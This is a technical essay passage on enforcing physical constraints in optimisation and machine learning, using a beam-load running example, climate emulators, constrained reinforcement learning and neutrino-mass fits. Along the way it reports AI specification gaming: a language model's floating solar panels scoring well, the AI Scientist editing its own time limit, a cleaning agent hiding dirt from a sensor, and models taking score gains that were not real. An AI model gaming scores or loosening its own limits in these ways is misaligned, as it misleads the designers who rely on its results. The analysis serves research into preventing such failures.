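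Ding and Do tested their own reward for exploits before relying on it and found nine ways to score without designing anything. The ones they describe in detail use shortcuts in the tasks without violating the physics. In one family of tasks, training raised a language model's success rate from 18.0 to 98.7 percent, but a simple rule that copied two numbers from the prompt achieved 96.3 percent. In the tasks they finally used for training, the model had to match a beam that the same simulator had already produced from a hidden design. An impossibly intense beam would gain nothing, so the lack of physical violations reflects the task as much as the model.

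### The score or the model?

For floating panels to appear, the language model had to propose one and the search had to keep it. Brenner and colleagues do not report what share of the proposals floated, but a single one could lead to a run full of floating panels, because the search, like the density-functional search, creates new candidates by modifying earlier high scorers. If one proposal in 290 floated, a search of about 200 candidates, the length of their later searches, would have an even chance of producing at least one.

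The model's proposals also depend on the score. The model receives each program's score and proposes changes to improve it, so if a floating panel raises the score, that is evidence that the user wants floating panels. This makes it hard to separate the model's contribution to a bad design from the score's.

The failure can reasonably be blamed on the score. Optimisers with no built-in knowledge fail in the same way, and the connectivity test removed floating panels from the winning designs even though Brenner and colleagues report no change to the language model. The request was also ambiguous. The model had to return a list of triangles and had no way to add a post or a bracket, so its output could have reflected a reading in which supports would be designed separately. A human designer might have read the same instructions that way.

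However, the patch's success does not show that the model stopped proposing floating panels, because the penalty would keep them from winning either way. A human designer who left the supports to someone else would probably have mentioned it. The model could have noted in a code comment that the upper panels needed a frame, but Brenner and colleagues do not report such a comment. The AI Scientist's edit to its own time limit is harder to excuse because that limit was explicit. The Minecraft result shows that changing the agent's training can prevent an exploit while the reward stays the same.

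Either change can therefore be enough to prevent a violation, but for a physical law that someone has already identified, enforcing it in the score or the simulator is more dependable than relying on the model's knowledge. A connectivity test applies to every candidate, whereas a model whose designs nearly always obey gravity can still produce one that doesn't. The model's knowledge matters more for laws that nobody has thought to write down. In the solar study, it was useful mainly when Antigravity inspected the finished designs.

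## Ways of putting the constraint back

A designer who knows that the beam breaks above 2 tonnes can deduct points from overloaded designs or remove them from the search. A deduction is easier to add to existing software, but if it has the wrong form or size, the optimiser will still overload the beam.

### Penalties

A quadratic penalty subtracts μ(x − 2)² from the score 6x − x² whenever x is above 2. The slope of the penalised score is zero when 6 − 2x − 2μ(x − 2) = 0, so the optimiser returns

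x = 2 + 1/(1 + μ).

With μ = 9 the load is 2.1 tonnes, and with μ = 99 it is 2.01. No finite μ brings it down to exactly 2, because at that limit the penalty's slope is zero while J is still rising by 2 points per tonne. A small enough violation therefore always adds more to J than the penalty subtracts.

Raising μ also makes the search harder. A gradient routine that moves by a fixed multiple of the slope converges only if that multiple is below 1/(1 + μ). With μ = 999, the multiple must be below 0.001, or the load keeps jumping back and forth across the limit.

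A linear penalty subtracts ρ(x − 2) above the limit, so it grows by ρ points per tonne as soon as the load passes 2 tonnes. A penalty of 1 point per tonne still leaves the load at 2.5 tonnes, but any ρ at or above the shadow price of 2 brings it down to exactly 2 tonnes. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the general rule that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to be exact, and only certain penalties with a corner are exact at a finite coefficient.

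The corner can also keep the load from settling. Suppose ρ = 10 and the routine changes the load by 0.1 times the slope. Just above the limit the slope is −8, so the routine lowers the load by 0.8 tonnes, then raises it past the limit again and repeats. The load bounces between about 1.2 and 2.2 tonnes. Smaller steps would reduce the bouncing but slow the search.

The shadow price is also not always large enough to prevent a violation. In the example with a 4-tonne limit and a higher peak at 8 tonnes, the shadow price at x = 3 is zero. The peak at 8 tonnes scores 3 points more and exceeds the limit by 4 tonnes, so the penalty must be more than 0.75 points per tonne. A flat deduction, like the factor of 0.9 per failed test in the density-functional search, must exceed the whole gain from the violation, which is 1 point for the 2-tonne beam. It also gives a gradient routine no slope to follow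 back within the limit.

Many machine-learning systems use a cruder penalty, subtracting a multiple of the constrained quantity even below the limit. For the beam, this gives x = 3 − ρ/2 for every ρ, so only ρ = 2 gives the right load of 2 tonnes. A coefficient of 4 halves the load to 1 tonne for no benefit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call this fixed weighted-sum penalisation and argue against using it for non-negotiable requirements. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations.

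### Letting the optimiser find the price

An augmented Lagrangian method estimates the shadow price over successive rounds of optimisation. It subtracts a linear term, λ(x − 2), and a quadratic term, μ(x − 2)², from the objective. After each round, it raises λ by 2μ times the remaining violation. This increase equals the slope of the quadratic term at the current answer, which is the part of the shadow price that λ does not yet include. The rounds below use μ = 9 and start with λ = 0.

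| Round | Price, λ | Load returned (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.001 |
| 4 | 1.998 | 2.0001 |

A quadratic penalty alone would need μ = 9,999 to match the last row. If the load falls below the limit, the method lowers λ, though never below zero, so λ ends up at zero for a constraint that doesn't bind.

The simpler Lagrangian approach leaves out the quadratic term and adjusts λ slightly after every step of the search. It works on the beam but can fail when the objective is concave. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The right answer is x = 0.524, but the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is lowest at one end of the range for every c. The optimiser returns π/2 when c is below 1, which violates the limit, and 0 when c is above 1, which is stricter than necessary. Updating λ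 without the quadratic term does not converge here. With enough damping, which is equivalent to adding that term, the updates reached the right answer at every limit tested.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared the effort of tuning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent, and tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude. None of the 20 gave an average right at 70 percent when used as a fixed coefficient, but 15 did when used as the step size for updating the multiplier. The constrained classifier reached 84 percent accuracy, while the closest fixed coefficient met the requirement but reached only 74 percent. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a coefficient that worked. The constrained method added about 5 percent to the computation per run, so it saves computation overall if it avoids even one repeat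 of the training.

### Building the limit into the search

Any of these methods can pass through infeasible designs before reaching an answer. A hard constraint prevents this by removing those designs from the search space.

One way is to change variables. For example, software can search over the logarithm of a concentration to keep it positive. For the beam, writing x = 2 − exp(ζ) and searching over ζ keeps every load below 2 tonnes. The search is slow when the constraint binds, because the best load is then exactly 2 tonnes, which no finite ζ gives, and the slope with respect to ζ shrinks as the load approaches that limit. A routine that starts at 1 tonne and changes ζ by 0.1 times the slope at each step needs about 500 steps to get within 0.01 tonnes of the limit, and about 5,000 to get within 0.001. Writing x = 2 − z² avoids this problem because z = 0 gives a load of exactly 2 tonnes.

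The same idea can constrain the output of a whole network. Suppose one end of a metal rod is held at 20 degrees and s is the distance from that end. If the model computes temperature as 20 + s·v(s), where v is a neural network, the temperature at s = 0 is 20 whatever v returns. *Reliability-Aware Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) uses this construction for boundary values. For quantities that repeat in space, it gives the network periodic coordinates instead of the position, so the output must repeat too. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) describes a similar transformation that keeps a value between two bounds.

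Projection instead lets the optimiser leave the feasible set, then moves the result to the nearest feasible point. For the beam, any load above 2 tonnes becomes 2 tonnes. Suppose a sealed vessel holds 10 moles of carbon and a model assigns 5, 4 and 2.2 moles to three compounds. The total is 1.2 too high, so projection subtracts 0.4 from each. If the predictions were 6, 5 and 0.2, the same correction would make the last amount negative. The nearest point with a total of 10 and no negative amounts is 5.5, 4.5 and 0, and finding it requires applying both constraints together.

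Projection is practical only when the nearest feasible point is easy to calculate. Force fields that predict forces directly can give an isolated group of atoms a net push, which is physically impossible. Bigi and colleagues call this easy to remedy, since subtracting the total force removes it. Violations of energy conservation have no such quick correction, because conservation depends on how the forces in many different arrangements of the atoms are related. It would be even harder to define the nearest sound structure to a floating solar panel.

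For laws of this kind, the architecture can do the work. A Hamiltonian neural network, which *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (2024) gives as an example, predicts a single energy function H of position q and momentum p. The model then calculates the motion from its slopes. Position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q, so H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

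The cancellation holds for any H, including an untrained one, so the model always conserves H, though H may not be the system's true energy. Such a network also cannot represent friction, so if a designer uses it for a real pendulum, the model will conserve energy that the pendulum loses to its surroundings. A symmetry is easier to build in. If a formula for a molecule's energy uses only the distances between atoms, turning the molecule cannot change the formula's output.

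### A controlled comparison in climate modelling

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns much wider than a cloud, so they have to approximate how clouds move heat and water within each column. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to do this in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. Their data came from a two-year simulation of a planet covered in ocean, with 42 million samples for training and another 42 million for the final test. Every prediction should conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation.

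They compared three kinds of network. The first minimised only the prediction error. The second minimised a weighted average of that error and the squared violation of the four conservation laws. The third predicted all but four of its outputs, then used fixed layers to calculate those four from the laws, much like predicting two of the carbon compounds and obtaining the third by subtraction. They tried more than 200 networks in each search for good settings, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

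| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 150 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with 1% weight | 150 | 38 |
| Network, hard constraint | 150 | 0.00000000085 |

(Both columns are for the test data, in squared watts per square metre.)

The unconstrained network had half the error of linear regression but broke the laws more badly. Its violation corresponds to a typical imbalance of about 9.5 watts per square metre, and the penalty reduced this only to about 6. Beucler and colleagues warn that in a long simulation the spurious energy may exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases. A heavier penalty, with 99 percent of the weight on the laws, cut the violation to 3.0 but raised the error to 380, which is worse than linear regression.

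The hard constraint added very little error here. The errors of the three networks were 149, 151 and 152. But the constrained network was harder to train, and it was less accurate on the outputs it calculated by subtraction, because these absorb the errors of all the others. Doubling the weight of those outputs in the training score largely removed this inaccuracy but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

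Beucler and colleagues also tried training a network without the constraint and calculating the last four outputs afterwards. The overall error was within 3 percent of the constrained network's. But in one pair of models, the error in a humidity output obtained by subtraction was 240, compared with 44 when the constraint was present during training. Correcting outputs after training can therefore satisfy the constraint but leave some of them inaccurate.

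Satisfying the four laws also did not guarantee good predictions in a warmer climate, because a network can conserve energy exactly and still move it to the wrong place.

### When a hard constraint costs accuracy

Most later results also show that fitting the data closely does not enforce a physical law. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports that an unconstrained network modeling a simulated distillation process had a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on validation data, yet violated the known equations by 0.24 on average. It also reports testing penalty weights from 0.1 to 100 and finding it difficult to choose one that gave both a good fit and a small violation.

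The effect of hard constraints on accuracy varies more. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022), which adds fine detail to coarse climate data, found that the constraints improved predictions. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) found that enforcing conservation stopped the simulated atmosphere from drifting in unphysical ways, but improved forecasts only slightly. Such drift matters a great deal in a climate projection, though it may matter little in a forecast of a few days.

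A hard constraint can also increase the measured error when the reference data violate it. According to *WIND* (2026), most AI weather models don't enforce conservation, partly because they learn from a historical reconstruction of the weather that doesn't strictly conserve mass and energy. If the true total is 10 but the data add up to 10.2, a model that satisfies the constraint cannot match the data.

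Bigi and colleagues found that their own force field was less accurate when it predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. However, *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) reports that direct-force models held the best scores on three public benchmarks, despite significant energy drift in simulations. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) suggests that fitting forces and energies separately gives such models extra flexibility. Another possible reason, according to Bigi and colleagues, is that the reference energies and forces for metals can be slightly inconsistent with each other, and two of those benchmarks contain many metals. If so, part of the apparent advantage comes from reproducing errors in the data.

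The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) advises considering hard constraints first. It accepts penalties when a requirement is not strict, or when a hard constraint would be difficult or cumbersome to build or would greatly slow the optimisation. This seems right for conservation laws and simple limits, provided the designer checks that the law applies to the system being modelled, not just to an idealised version of it.

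### Keeping the limit apart from the reward

In reinforcement learning, the constraint can be restored by modelling the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one average reward while keeping other averages within stated limits. Algorithms usually enforce these limits with Lagrange multipliers, which rise when the agent breaks a limit and fall when it is within the limit.

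A hard constraint is most useful when the designer knows the limit but not how large a penalty would enforce it. A 2-tonne limit set by the strength of a beam stays the same if the load becomes more valuable, but the penalty needed to enforce it changes. If the score changes from 6x − x² to 10x − x², the shadow price at 2 tonnes rises from 2 to 6 points per tonne, and a penalty of 3 points per tonne no longer keeps the beam from breaking. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, makes the same point about subtracting learning-related penalties from a reward for engagement. Reward hacking can remain the best policy if the reward for engagement is large enough.

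Some goals cannot be achieved with any fixed set of reward weights. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each place solves the problem. A designer might instead give a reward of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the agent returns to the base every other step and spends too little time in the regions. If w is above 1, it can stay in one region forever. If w is exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent may not learn the right one. If the two regions have different rewards, the agent neglects the one with the lower reward.

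Adjusting the weights during training doesn't fully solve this, because each setting still produces a policy that favours the wrong regions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates. When the agent has neglected a region, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there. They prove that if some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, the agent's long-run averages meet the limits and its reward is close to the best possible.

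Limiting only averages is a serious restriction for physical constraints. A controller that alternates between loads of 1 and 3 tonnes has an average load of 2, and it breaks the beam. The designer could instead limit the share of overloaded steps to zero, but no policy can do better than zero, so none can meet the limit with room to spare and the guarantee no longer applies. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that ordinary penalties don't guarantee strict compliance either. Removing the forbidden actions is safer for a limit that must hold at every moment. Constrained reinforcement learning suits limits on totals, such as fuel use or accumulated wear.

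A method labelled "constrained" may use a fixed penalty instead of a true constraint. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a small grid with four pieces of dirt and a sensor that could not detect dirt under a rug. When its reward came only from the sensor, the agent covered two pieces and delivered none to the bin. Osei then trained a new agent with a fixed penalty of 2 points each time it covered dirt or finished while still carrying some. This agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the second agent also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, those demonstrations dropped out of the agent's memory and its performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

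Osei proves that in this environment the rise in the sensor's score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The second agent raised the score by 3, with 2 deliveries and 1 penalised event. The sensor still counted one piece of dirt as cleaned because the agent had picked it up, although the dirt never reached the bin. The equation can hold only because Osei designed the environment and knew both ways of fooling the sensor.

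### Constraints that nobody has thought of

Every method so far needs someone to state the constraint, which is the main objection to treating constraints as a general remedy. SafeStan, for example, can exclude unnormalised programs because its designers worked out what normalisation requires, but it does not rule out a negative concentration. There are at least three replies to this objection.

The simplest approach is to add each constraint when a violation reveals it, as Brenner and colleagues did with the solar panels. *nearest unblocked*, an Alignment Forum entry, explains that this can fail because, when a penalty excludes one bad solution, the next-best may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. Suppose the beam breaks at 3 tonnes and someone bans loads between 2.5 and 3.5. The optimiser moves to 2.5, which still scores 8.75 and breaks the beam. Banning everything above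 2 tonnes solves the problem because it addresses the reason for the failure rather than one example of it. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, explores having the system learn such a general patch from several specific ones.

Patching the objective after a violation works well for laws that someone can state in general form, but less well for requirements such as buildability, which each patch covers only in part. It is also suitable only when the first violation is tolerable, as it is with a simulated panel but not with a fusion reactor.

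Another reply is to make the optimiser uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and not as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to choose rewards that work well in the environment used for testing:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. Two possible true rewards that are identical throughout the test environment are equally consistent with the written reward.

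Suppose the designer tested the beam only with loads up to 1.5 tonnes. The score 6x − x² fits those tests, but so does any score that matches it up to 1.5 and drops to zero at some breaking point above that. A cautious planner that considers all of these scores picks the load with the highest worst-case score, which is 1.5 tonnes, for a score of 6.75. The beam survives even though the designer never specified a limit. The planner gives up 1.25 points compared with the best safe load, and would give up 2.25 if the real limit were 4 tonnes.

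Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The designer knew about grass, dirt and targets, but 5 percent of the test map was lava, which the written reward did not penalise. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 measurements for each square instead of the name of the terrain, and inverse reward design still did better than following the reward literally. The advantage was less clear when a classifier that had not been trained on lava first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target.

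The set of possible true rewards that the planner considers must include one that penalises lava, or something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that this set can differ from the set the designer chose from, so it can include terms that the designer had no means of writing. Someone still has to choose the set of possible true rewards. If no reward in it can represent a broken beam, the planner has no reason to avoid 3 tonnes.

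Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. This is a problem for design searches, which are meant to find something new. Panels that hung in mid-air were unlike the flat panel and open cube used to check the solar simulator, so a cautious search might have rejected them. It might equally have rejected the south-facing cavity that beat the human design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will be important. This looks like the better use of the method in engineering, since having to ask about an unfamiliar design is a smaller drawback than rejecting all of them.

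The remaining option is to optimise less. Quantilization does this by drawing candidates from a trusted source, ranking them by score and picking one at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. In the earlier example with one high-scoring violation per 10,000 candidates, taking the best of 10,000 draws returned a violation 63 percent of the time. Picking at random from the top 1 percent returns a violation 1 percent of the time, and nobody has to know what the constraint is.

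The protection depends on violations being rare in the trusted source. If 1 percent of candidates broke the constraint and they all scored highest, they would make up the entire top 1 percent. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted source would come from. Past designs by human engineers might work for solar panels, but a search that modifies its own high scorers would not, because it can produce hundreds of new candidates from one floating panel.

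*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation will be worthwhile, because it weakens the system's planning everywhere, not only where the objective is wrong. This criticism is strongest when the best designs are much better than merely good ones. In the solar study, the design found by the search was only slightly better than the human one, so a less thorough search would have lost little.

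The same work is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. Training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon gives an agent no incentive to set up an exploit over many steps, and it doesn't necessarily make the agent worse at short tasks. But the physical violations in the solar study needed no long plan, because the simulator rewards a floating panel as soon as the program places it.

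## Finding violations that the score does not show

A 3-tonne load scores 9 whether the beam breaks above 2 tonnes or never breaks, because the objective J contains no term for breaking. Calculating J more precisely therefore cannot reveal the limit. Finding it requires measuring a quantity that differs between a beam that holds and one that breaks, such as how far the beam bends.

### Tests outside the score

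A known law provides a test that needs no reference data. Duston and colleagues' four tests of density functionals work this way, and so does the upper bound on the solar yield. A limiting case, a situation simple enough to have a known answer, can also provide a test. If one solar panel lies directly above an identical one and the gap between them shrinks to zero, the pair should collect no more light than a single panel. A simulator that gives twice the yield at a gap of a tenth of a millimetre fails the test. A few such runs before the search began could have exposed the fault that led to the stacked panels, though not the missing supports.

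A second simulator can reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer. In the spring example, halving the time step cut the final energy of the fastest motion more than a hundredfold, so at least one of the two results was wrong. Only the winning designs need a second run, so the second simulator can be slow and accurate. But it has to rest on different assumptions from the first, since two ray tracers that both leave out weight will give the same result for a floating panel.

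New data help if a change in conditions affects the fault and the quantity of interest differently. For example, the chemist who got a negative concentration could measure a blank sample, which contains none of the chemical. It would read about −1.5 instead of zero, revealing the background error present in every ordinary reading.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Suppose a detector counts particles in ten one-minute intervals, and the counts average 10 with a standard deviation of 6. The model assumes a steady source, so the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation at that average is about 3.2. The check has four steps:

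1. Fit the model to the counts, which gives a posterior for the source's rate.
2. Draw a rate from the posterior and simulate ten new counts with it.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic of the simulated counts, here their standard deviation.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the fraction, u, of simulations in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

A value of u near 0 or 1 means that the model cannot reproduce this feature of the data. Here fewer than one simulation in 1,000 has a standard deviation of 6 or more, so either the source or the detector is probably unsteady. Checking the average would not have revealed this, because the fitted rate matches it.

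If the detector misses half the particles at random, the counts still follow a Poisson distribution, so the model passes the check even though the fitted rate is half the true one. A posterior predictive check can catch a physical fault that leaves a pattern the model cannot reproduce, but not one that a different parameter value can account for. The chemist's impossible model also passes, because a concentration of −1 reproduces readings that average −1.

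### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether the fitting procedure recovers values that the tester already knows:

1. Draw a value of the unknown from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model with that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and take, say, 99 draws from the resulting posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the known value. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.
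5. Repeat many times and compare how often each rank occurs.

If the calculation is exact, the known value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution for any given dataset, so each rank from 0 to 99 should occur 1 percent of the time. If the approximate posterior has the right centre but half the right standard deviation, about 11 percent of the ranks will be 0 and about 11 percent will be 99.

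The method can therefore catch errors in the calculation, such as a q that is too narrow, but not missing physics, because it never uses real data. If a model omits gravity, its simulated data will too, and the fit will still recover the model's parameters correctly. Likewise, a prior that allows negative concentrations will produce some, and the fit will recover them. Simulating the data in step 2 with a more complete physical model could test for missing physics, if such a model is available.

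The result also depends on which number the tester ranks. A faulty program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior would pass the test above, because the known value is also a draw from the prior. Ranking the likelihood of the data would expose the fault, since the data are usually more likely under the known value that generated them than under a random draw. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) allows any function of the unknowns and the data as a test quantity, and argues that this choice affects which errors the method can detect.

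### How many faulty programs do these checks catch?

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well such checks find errors in probabilistic programs. They paired 20 correct programs with faulty versions that still ran, and generated ten datasets for each pair. The 14 types of fault included using a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows.

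They combined the two methods above with sampler diagnostics, which show whether the fitting algorithm explored the posterior properly, and held-out density, which measures how well a program predicts new data. A program failed if its held-out density was more than 0.15 nats per data point below that of the correct program.

| Check | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
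| Unit tests (does it run and return finite numbers?) | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density alone | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same two plus held-out density | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged correct and faulty programs equally often, so it did not help detect this kind of fault. The 88 percent figure applies only when the user already has the correct program to compare with. Without one, the detection rate was 62 percent. It rose to 78 percent when an automated search fitted a small library of standard models and used the best one for comparison.

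Two of the faults resemble an omitted physical constraint. In one, the program uses a normal distribution for data that can only be positive. The checks caught this fault almost every time because the limit is visible in the data. In the other, the program fits a straight line to a quantity with limits, such as a probability, and clips the line at those limits. The checks caught only 26 percent of these cases because the clipped line often matched the statistics they tested. Xu and colleagues also warn that no predictive check can distinguish between two programs that make the same predictions for different reasons.

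They then had nine language models write programs from plain descriptions that did not say which distribution to use. Of the programs that ran, between 15 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47 percent (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong, and the unit tests caught none of them. Seven of the more capable models then tried to repair 98 faulty programs. They repaired 84 percent when given the results of the statistical checks, 46 percent with no feedback, and 36 percent when told only that the unit tests had passed. They apparently treated the pass as evidence that nothing needed fixing. The repair rate may be lower than 84 percent in ordinary use, because the checks that guided the repairs included a comparison with the correct program.

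### Optical experiments with a withheld reference

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true answer and can hide it from the optimiser. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this to count how often the score rose without any physical improvement. (Its first author is Ning Xu, not the Jian Xu of the previous study.) Language models ran three simulated optical experiments: shaping a beam of light, measuring an object's height from patterns projected onto it, and reconstructing a wave's phase from interference fringes. At each step, the model chose an operation, such as projecting another pattern, and then saw how its score changed.

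Some of the models also received residuals, which are separate numbers that each measure how far a result departs from one physical condition. In beam shaping, for example, one residual measures the light that falls outside the intended region. The program calculates residuals from the observations alone. After each experiment, the researchers compared the result with a withheld reference, such as the object's true height map. They counted a false gain whenever the score rose by more than its measurement error but agreement with the reference did not improve.

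The main comparison covered 7,486 decisions on 90 problems. The researchers also varied the instructions, either asking neutrally for the next valid operation or telling the model to prioritize an immediate rise in the score.

| Feedback | False gains, neutral instruction | False gains, score-first instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% | 39.0% |
| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The residuals cut false gains by a factor of more than 20 under either instruction, and the difference persisted under all 25 combinations of error tolerances the researchers tried. In beam shaping, the score could rise while light moved outside the intended region, because the score did not fully count that light. In height measurement, the score could rise as more of the object appeared to be covered, even if the extra points had no valid depth. These results are physically possible, so they are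 closer to the boat that circled for points than to a floating panel.

The form of the feedback also affected the rate of false gains. In a separate test, they made up 39.5 percent of decisions with the score alone, 11.6 percent when a single number combined all the violations, and 2.3 percent when the residuals were reported separately. A single total can fall even as one violation grows, if another shrinks by more, and the model can't tell from the total which condition to correct.

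The residuals worked because someone had already identified what the score left out. A simple fixed rule that used the same residuals did about as well as the language models. It reached the targets with slightly less of the measurement budget on familiar problems and slightly more on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra information in the residuals. If no residual covers a condition, only a comparison with the withheld reference would reveal a false gain.

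In a real experiment the true answer is unknown, so a reference has to come from another instrument. Xu and colleagues chose a measurement procedure in simulation and tested it on a real circuit board, and they also measured the board's surface with a laser profiler accurate to half a micrometre. The procedure reached its target with 60.0 percent of the allowed projections on average, compared with 95.8 percent for a standard procedure. They did not count false gains on the real equipment, so the false-gain rates apply only to the simulations.

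### Leaving a constraint out on purpose

Suppose many laboratories measure a quantity that cannot be negative and whose true value is zero, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. About half the results will be negative. If every laboratory reports its negative results as zero, the average will stay near 0.4 however many laboratories take part, whereas the average of the raw results would approach zero. An impossible value can therefore be useful evidence, and one too far below zero to be chance points to a fault in the data or the model.

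Cosmologists' estimates of neutrino mass are a current example. Neutrinos are very light particles of three types, and laboratory experiments on how they change type show that the three masses add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts (eV, used here as a unit of mass). The total also affects how the universe expanded. In *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape*, Elbers, Aviles and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) map of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, and from the cosmic microwave background, which is light left over from the early universe. When they ruled out negative masses, the total came out below 0.064 eV with 95 percent probability, and the constraint was binding because the most probable value was exactly zero, the lowest value allowed.

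To find out where the data would lead without it, they needed a model that makes predictions for negative masses. In ordinary physics, a neutrino's energy is √(p² + a²m²), where p is its momentum, m its mass and a the size of the universe relative to today. The mass appears only as a square, so −0.1 would give the same energy as 0.1. Elbers, Frenk and colleagues (2024), in *Negative neutrino masses as a mirage of dark energy*, introduced an effective mass that gives the energy the same sign as m:

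ε = sgn(m) √(p² + a²m²).

Nothing changes for positive masses, but neutrinos with negative masses subtract energy from the universe. Their other effects reverse too. For example, they strengthen the clumping of matter, which real neutrinos slow. In the late universe, p is small and ε is close to a·m, so the contribution passes smoothly through zero as m changes sign. In the early universe, p dominates, and the change of sign would make the neutrinos' radiation negative. The model offsets this by adding about six massless types of neutrino, which keeps the early expansion unchanged.

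### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

*No νs is Good News* (2024), an early fit, defined negative mass by its effect on how matter bends the background light and found −0.16 ± 0.09 eV. The 2024 version of the effective mass gave −0.125 eV with DESI's first data release. With the second release, Elbers and colleagues found −0.101 eV, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 eV. The discrepancy with the laboratory minimum is 3.0σ, which chance would produce about once in 370 cases. Two other measures of the discrepancy gave 2.7σ and 4.0σ.

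The result does not depend on DESI alone. *The Cosmological Preference for Negative Neutrino Mass* (2024) found that the preference predates DESI and barely changes when data from an older galaxy survey replace some of DESI's. *Living at the Edge* (2024) called the preference "not yet compelling" and asked for a test with a different analysis of the background light that avoids a known anomaly in how that light bends. Elbers and colleagues ran the effective-mass fit with that analysis the following year. The estimate moved to −0.067 eV, which is still negative but weakens the disagreement.

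Their results also show what we can miss when a fit allows only positive values. All the fits below use DESI and the background light, and the second adds a set of supernovae (exploding stars). The models differ in how they treat dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

| Assumed density of dark energy | Upper limit, positive masses only (eV) | Estimate, negative masses allowed (eV) |
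|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.064 | −0.101 (+0.047, −0.056) |
| Follows a fixed power law (with supernovae) | 0.059 | −0.191 ± 0.061 |
| Follows a law that itself changes | 0.163 | 0.000 (+0.10, −0.08) |

The second limit is tighter than the first only because the estimate has moved further into the impossible region. The last column shows that the second estimate is less precise. Someone who saw only the positive-only limits could mistake this worsening conflict for a more precise measurement.

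### Competing explanations

No single measurement error seems likely to explain the negative mass. Elbers and colleagues calculate that DESI's distances would have to be wrong by more than 1 percent, well above any known error.

A more plausible candidate is the optical depth, which measures how much of the background light scattered off free electrons after the first stars formed. The Planck satellite measured it as 0.054 ± 0.007. Raising it to 0.074 reduces the disagreement from 3.0σ to 1.7σ, and the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reports that a value of about 0.09 could remove it. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) also finds that a high optical depth allows a physical mass without changing the standard model of cosmology. But such values conflict with Planck's measurement and, according to Elbers and colleagues, with most other evidence about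 that period. *A Burst of Reionization in the Dark Ages* (2026) proposes an extra, early episode of scattering, but this raises the probability of a positive mass only from 18 to 30 percent.

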